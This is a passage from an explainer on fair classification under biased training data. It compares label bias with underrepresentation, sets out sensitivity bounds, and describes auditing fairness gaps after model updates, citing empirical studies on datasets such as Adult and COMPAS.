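- With different rates of label noise in the two groups, agreement in B fell as the rates moved apart.

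The simulation behind the last result enforced equalized odds, which the theory already rules out under Blum and Stangl's label bias, so the result isn't evidence against equal opportunity under that bias.

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, applied Blum and Stangl's bias model to four real datasets and a synthetic one. They tried 100 combinations of β_POS and β_NEG and ten flip rates up to 90%, and repeated each setting five times. Many standard fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, and plain logistic regression was often fairer. The three methods that stayed stable were reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's weights, and the exponentiated gradient reduction.

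The reduction was more stable under label bias than the theory would suggest for a method that enforces equalized odds. But stability only means that a method performs about as well with heavy bias as with light bias, so a stable method may not be close to the best rule.

### Is it better to leave a group out?

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared the effects of different kinds of bias on models trained without a fairness constraint. The researchers either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, whatever their label, or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested on data without the added bias. The models couldn't use group membership directly, so the researchers also measured how well the other features predicted it. In the last column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

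| Dataset and attribute | Equal opportunity gap, no added bias (points) | Group removed entirely | 20% of positives flipped | 80% of positives flipped | How well features predict the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 52 | 0.93 |
| Adult income, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 62 | 0.99 |
| Violent crime rates, ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 62 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 1.00 |
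| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 0.89 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 0.69 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.68 |

Removing 80% of the group (not shown in the table) had almost no effect. This agrees with the theory, because removing people at random, regardless of label, doesn't change which label is more common among similar people. Even removing the whole group did little harm in most cases, presumably because a rule learned from the other group worked about as well for both.

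Flipped labels did much more damage, especially where the features revealed the group. A flip rate of 80% leaves everyone in the group with at most a 20% chance of a positive label, so an accurate learner that can identify the group rejects everyone in it. A learner that can't identify the group harms both groups, which keeps the gap between them small but harms more people.

Mild label bias does more harm in the experiments than in the theorem. In the running example, an unconstrained learner tolerates any flip rate below 37.5% because nobody's true chance of being qualified is between 20% and 80%. Real data include people in that range, and a flip rate of 20% pushes everyone whose true chance is between 50% and 62.5% below the cutoff. This could explain why the gender gap on the Adult data rose from 8 to 21 points.

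In six of the eight cases with 20% of the positives flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave an equal opportunity gap no larger than including it did. The researchers conclude that omission can be preferable. The evidence is strongest for marital status, where omission reduced the gap by 13 points. In the other five cases, any reduction was smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions.

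Omitting a group's records can work only if the two groups need similar rules. It would be useless in Blum and Stangl's setting, where group B may have its own best rule and only B's records contain information about it. The experiment also didn't include a third option, keeping the group and imposing equal opportunity. An employer should try that before discarding anyone's records.

All these experiments treat the original labels as correct. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 benchmark datasets, including several used here, and found at least one serious source of bias in each. Injection experiments therefore show how well a method undoes the added bias, but not whether it corrects bias already in the data.

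### Varying the assumptions

If an audit is impossible, the employer can still calculate how the verdict depends on the bias. The table shows this for the 900-record file, assuming B's missing people are a random sample of its qualified members.

| Share of B's qualified people in the file | Real applicants | Errors of h* | Errors of the unconstrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | 180 | 175 |
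| 80% | 906 | 181 | 181 |
| 50% | 925 | 185 | 200 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 275 |

The employer doesn't need to know that the true share is 20%. If more than a fifth of B's qualified people are missing, h* is the more accurate rule. If none are missing, choosing h* adds only five errors.

The assumption that the bias is random matters more than the bias's exact size. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives bounds that don't need this assumption. Suppose 50 of B's 125 qualified people are wrongly labeled negative, as in the earlier label-bias example, and h* accepts 60 of the 75 who are labeled positive. If h* rejects all 50 mislabeled people, it accepts 60 of the 125 qualified people, or 48%. If it accepts all 50, it accepts 110 of 125, or 88%. The true rate is sure to be about 80%, as in group A, only if the errors are random.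 If there were five mislabeled people instead of 50, and still 75 labeled positive, the range would narrow to between 75% and 81%.

Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, where the label is rearrest and some people reoffend without being caught. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The researchers supposed that the two groups really reoffended at the same rate, with 12% of white defendants reoffending undetected. For most ways of distributing those people across the risk scores, the disparities were larger than those in the recorded data.

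Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of analysis for many combinations of bias and fairness criterion. On the Adult data, with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population unobserved, a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds could have the largest possible gap. Across 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity, which compares the share of accepted people who are qualified, was the least robust.

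These are worst cases, and a bound that allows every possible gap isn't evidence that the gap is large. More assumptions can make the bounds much tighter. If label errors are unrelated to features and, as Fogliato and colleagues assume, run in only one direction, an analyst can calculate exactly what share of qualified people a classifier rejects. Equal opportunity works because of this property. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding them one at a time, so that the analyst can see which one produces a reassuring answer.

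### Waiting for outcomes

Using the classifier eventually produces new evidence. If the employer adopts h*, it accepts 125 members of B, of whom 100 are qualified. Based on the file, the employer would have expected only 44%, or about 56. Even the first 20 hires from B would reveal a gap, with around 16 qualified instead of 9. The unconstrained rule, as noted earlier, would never produce such evidence.

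The employer still can't observe outcomes for the people h* rejects unless it accepts some of them. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the standard correction, which weights each observed outcome by one over the person's chance of acceptance, and notes that the estimates become very noisy when that chance is small. If the employer hires a random 5% of the 125 members of B whom h* rejects, it hires about six people, each with a weight of 20. One more qualified person among the six raises the estimated number of wrongly rejected people by 20.

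Later outcomes can also be biased. If the same prejudiced manager writes the performance reviews, they may repeat the original mistake. Fawkes and colleagues point to a subtler problem in lending. A bank may approve loans fairly but charge one group higher interest, which makes that group more likely to default. The repayment records then seem to justify rejecting the group.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

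The easiest failure to detect is a group in which everyone gets the same decision. Checking for it requires only the decisions and group membership, not labels. It happens when bias reverses the majority in B, and when the learner has to satisfy calibration on the 900-record file. Identical decisions are a good reason to audit the people the classifier rejects before using it, but they don't prove a mistake, since rejecting everyone in B was the most accurate rule for the second employer in the two-worlds example.

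A constraint may also hold on the file but fail in the audit. If the file is large enough, overfitting is an unlikely explanation, and the employer should suspect that the bias model is wrong. If demographic parity holds on the file but the classifier accepts 64% of B's real applicants and 50% of A's, people are probably missing at rates that depend on their qualifications. If equal opportunity fails in the audit, the bias probably depends on features. In the earlier example where only B's top-grade applicants were missing, the learner accepted about 93% of B's qualified people and 80% of A's. An audit with 185 qualified members of B would be just large enough to detect this, and separating the results by grade would help locate the cause.

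The multipliers can also signal problems during training. A multiplier that keeps growing while the gap stays open suggests that no available rule satisfies the constraint or that the learner isn't finding one. A multiplier that swings back and forth suggests that the step size is too large. Raising the cap on the multipliers fixes neither problem and can make the swings worse.

### Auditing after an update

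A classifier that passes an audit may not stay fair. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a 2025 study of 1,739,666 surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals, trained models on data from 2013 to predict deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery. It then tracked their performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Fairness gaps changed over time in both the original models and those the researchers kept updating. Updates intended to maintain overall performance sometimes closed a gap that had opened and sometimes widened it, so better overall accuracy after an update is weak evidence about fairness.

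The simplest response is to measure the gap again after each update. Measuring the demographic parity gap requires no true labels. A sample of about 3,506 people from each group is enough to measure one fixed model's gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Equal opportunity requires that many qualified people from each group, which is much harder to obtain.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose auditing future models in advance. The owner tells the auditor which kinds of model might replace the current one. The auditor then estimates the current model's demographic parity gap and finds either one or all of the possible replacements with about the same gap. For 1,000 possible replacements, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, finding one such replacement takes about 86,000 examples by their formula. Re-auditing each new model takes fewer examples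 if updates are rare.

For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu replace the VC dimension with the SP dimension, which is never larger. It counts patterns of decisions as one if they produce the same discrimination between the groups. For example, straight-line classifiers in two dimensions can label three points in eight ways, but when two of the points come from one group and one from the other, their formula reduces the count to five. In experiments with 1,000 examples, the reported error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on student data.

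An update can do harm even if the demographic parity gap stays constant. Suppose the employer replaces h* with a rule that makes the same decisions in A but reverses every decision in B. The new rule still accepts half of each group, so the demographic parity gap stays at zero. But it accepts only 20% of B's qualified people (25 of 125), compared with 80% of A's, so the equal opportunity gap rises from 0 to 60 points.

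Adding equal opportunity to the audit would catch this update, but other violations could remain. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ, satisfying a finite list of fairness criteria can't rule out a violation of some other criterion. In its framework, each criterion compares the groups' averages of one function of the features. The difference between the groups is a vector, each criterion is a direction, and a criterion holds if its direction is perpendicular to that vector. If every criterion on the list holds, the vector's own direction gives another criterion that fails.

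The theorem applies even with perfect labels and unlimited data. It may matter little to a practical audit, because the criterion that fails could be one that nobody cares about, such as a difference in average commuting distance that has no effect on hiring. For yes-or-no decisions, two equations are enough to establish equalized odds between two groups, but not for smaller groups within them, such as older women in B. An employer should report which criteria the classifier passed and for which groups, rather than certify it as "fair" without qualification.
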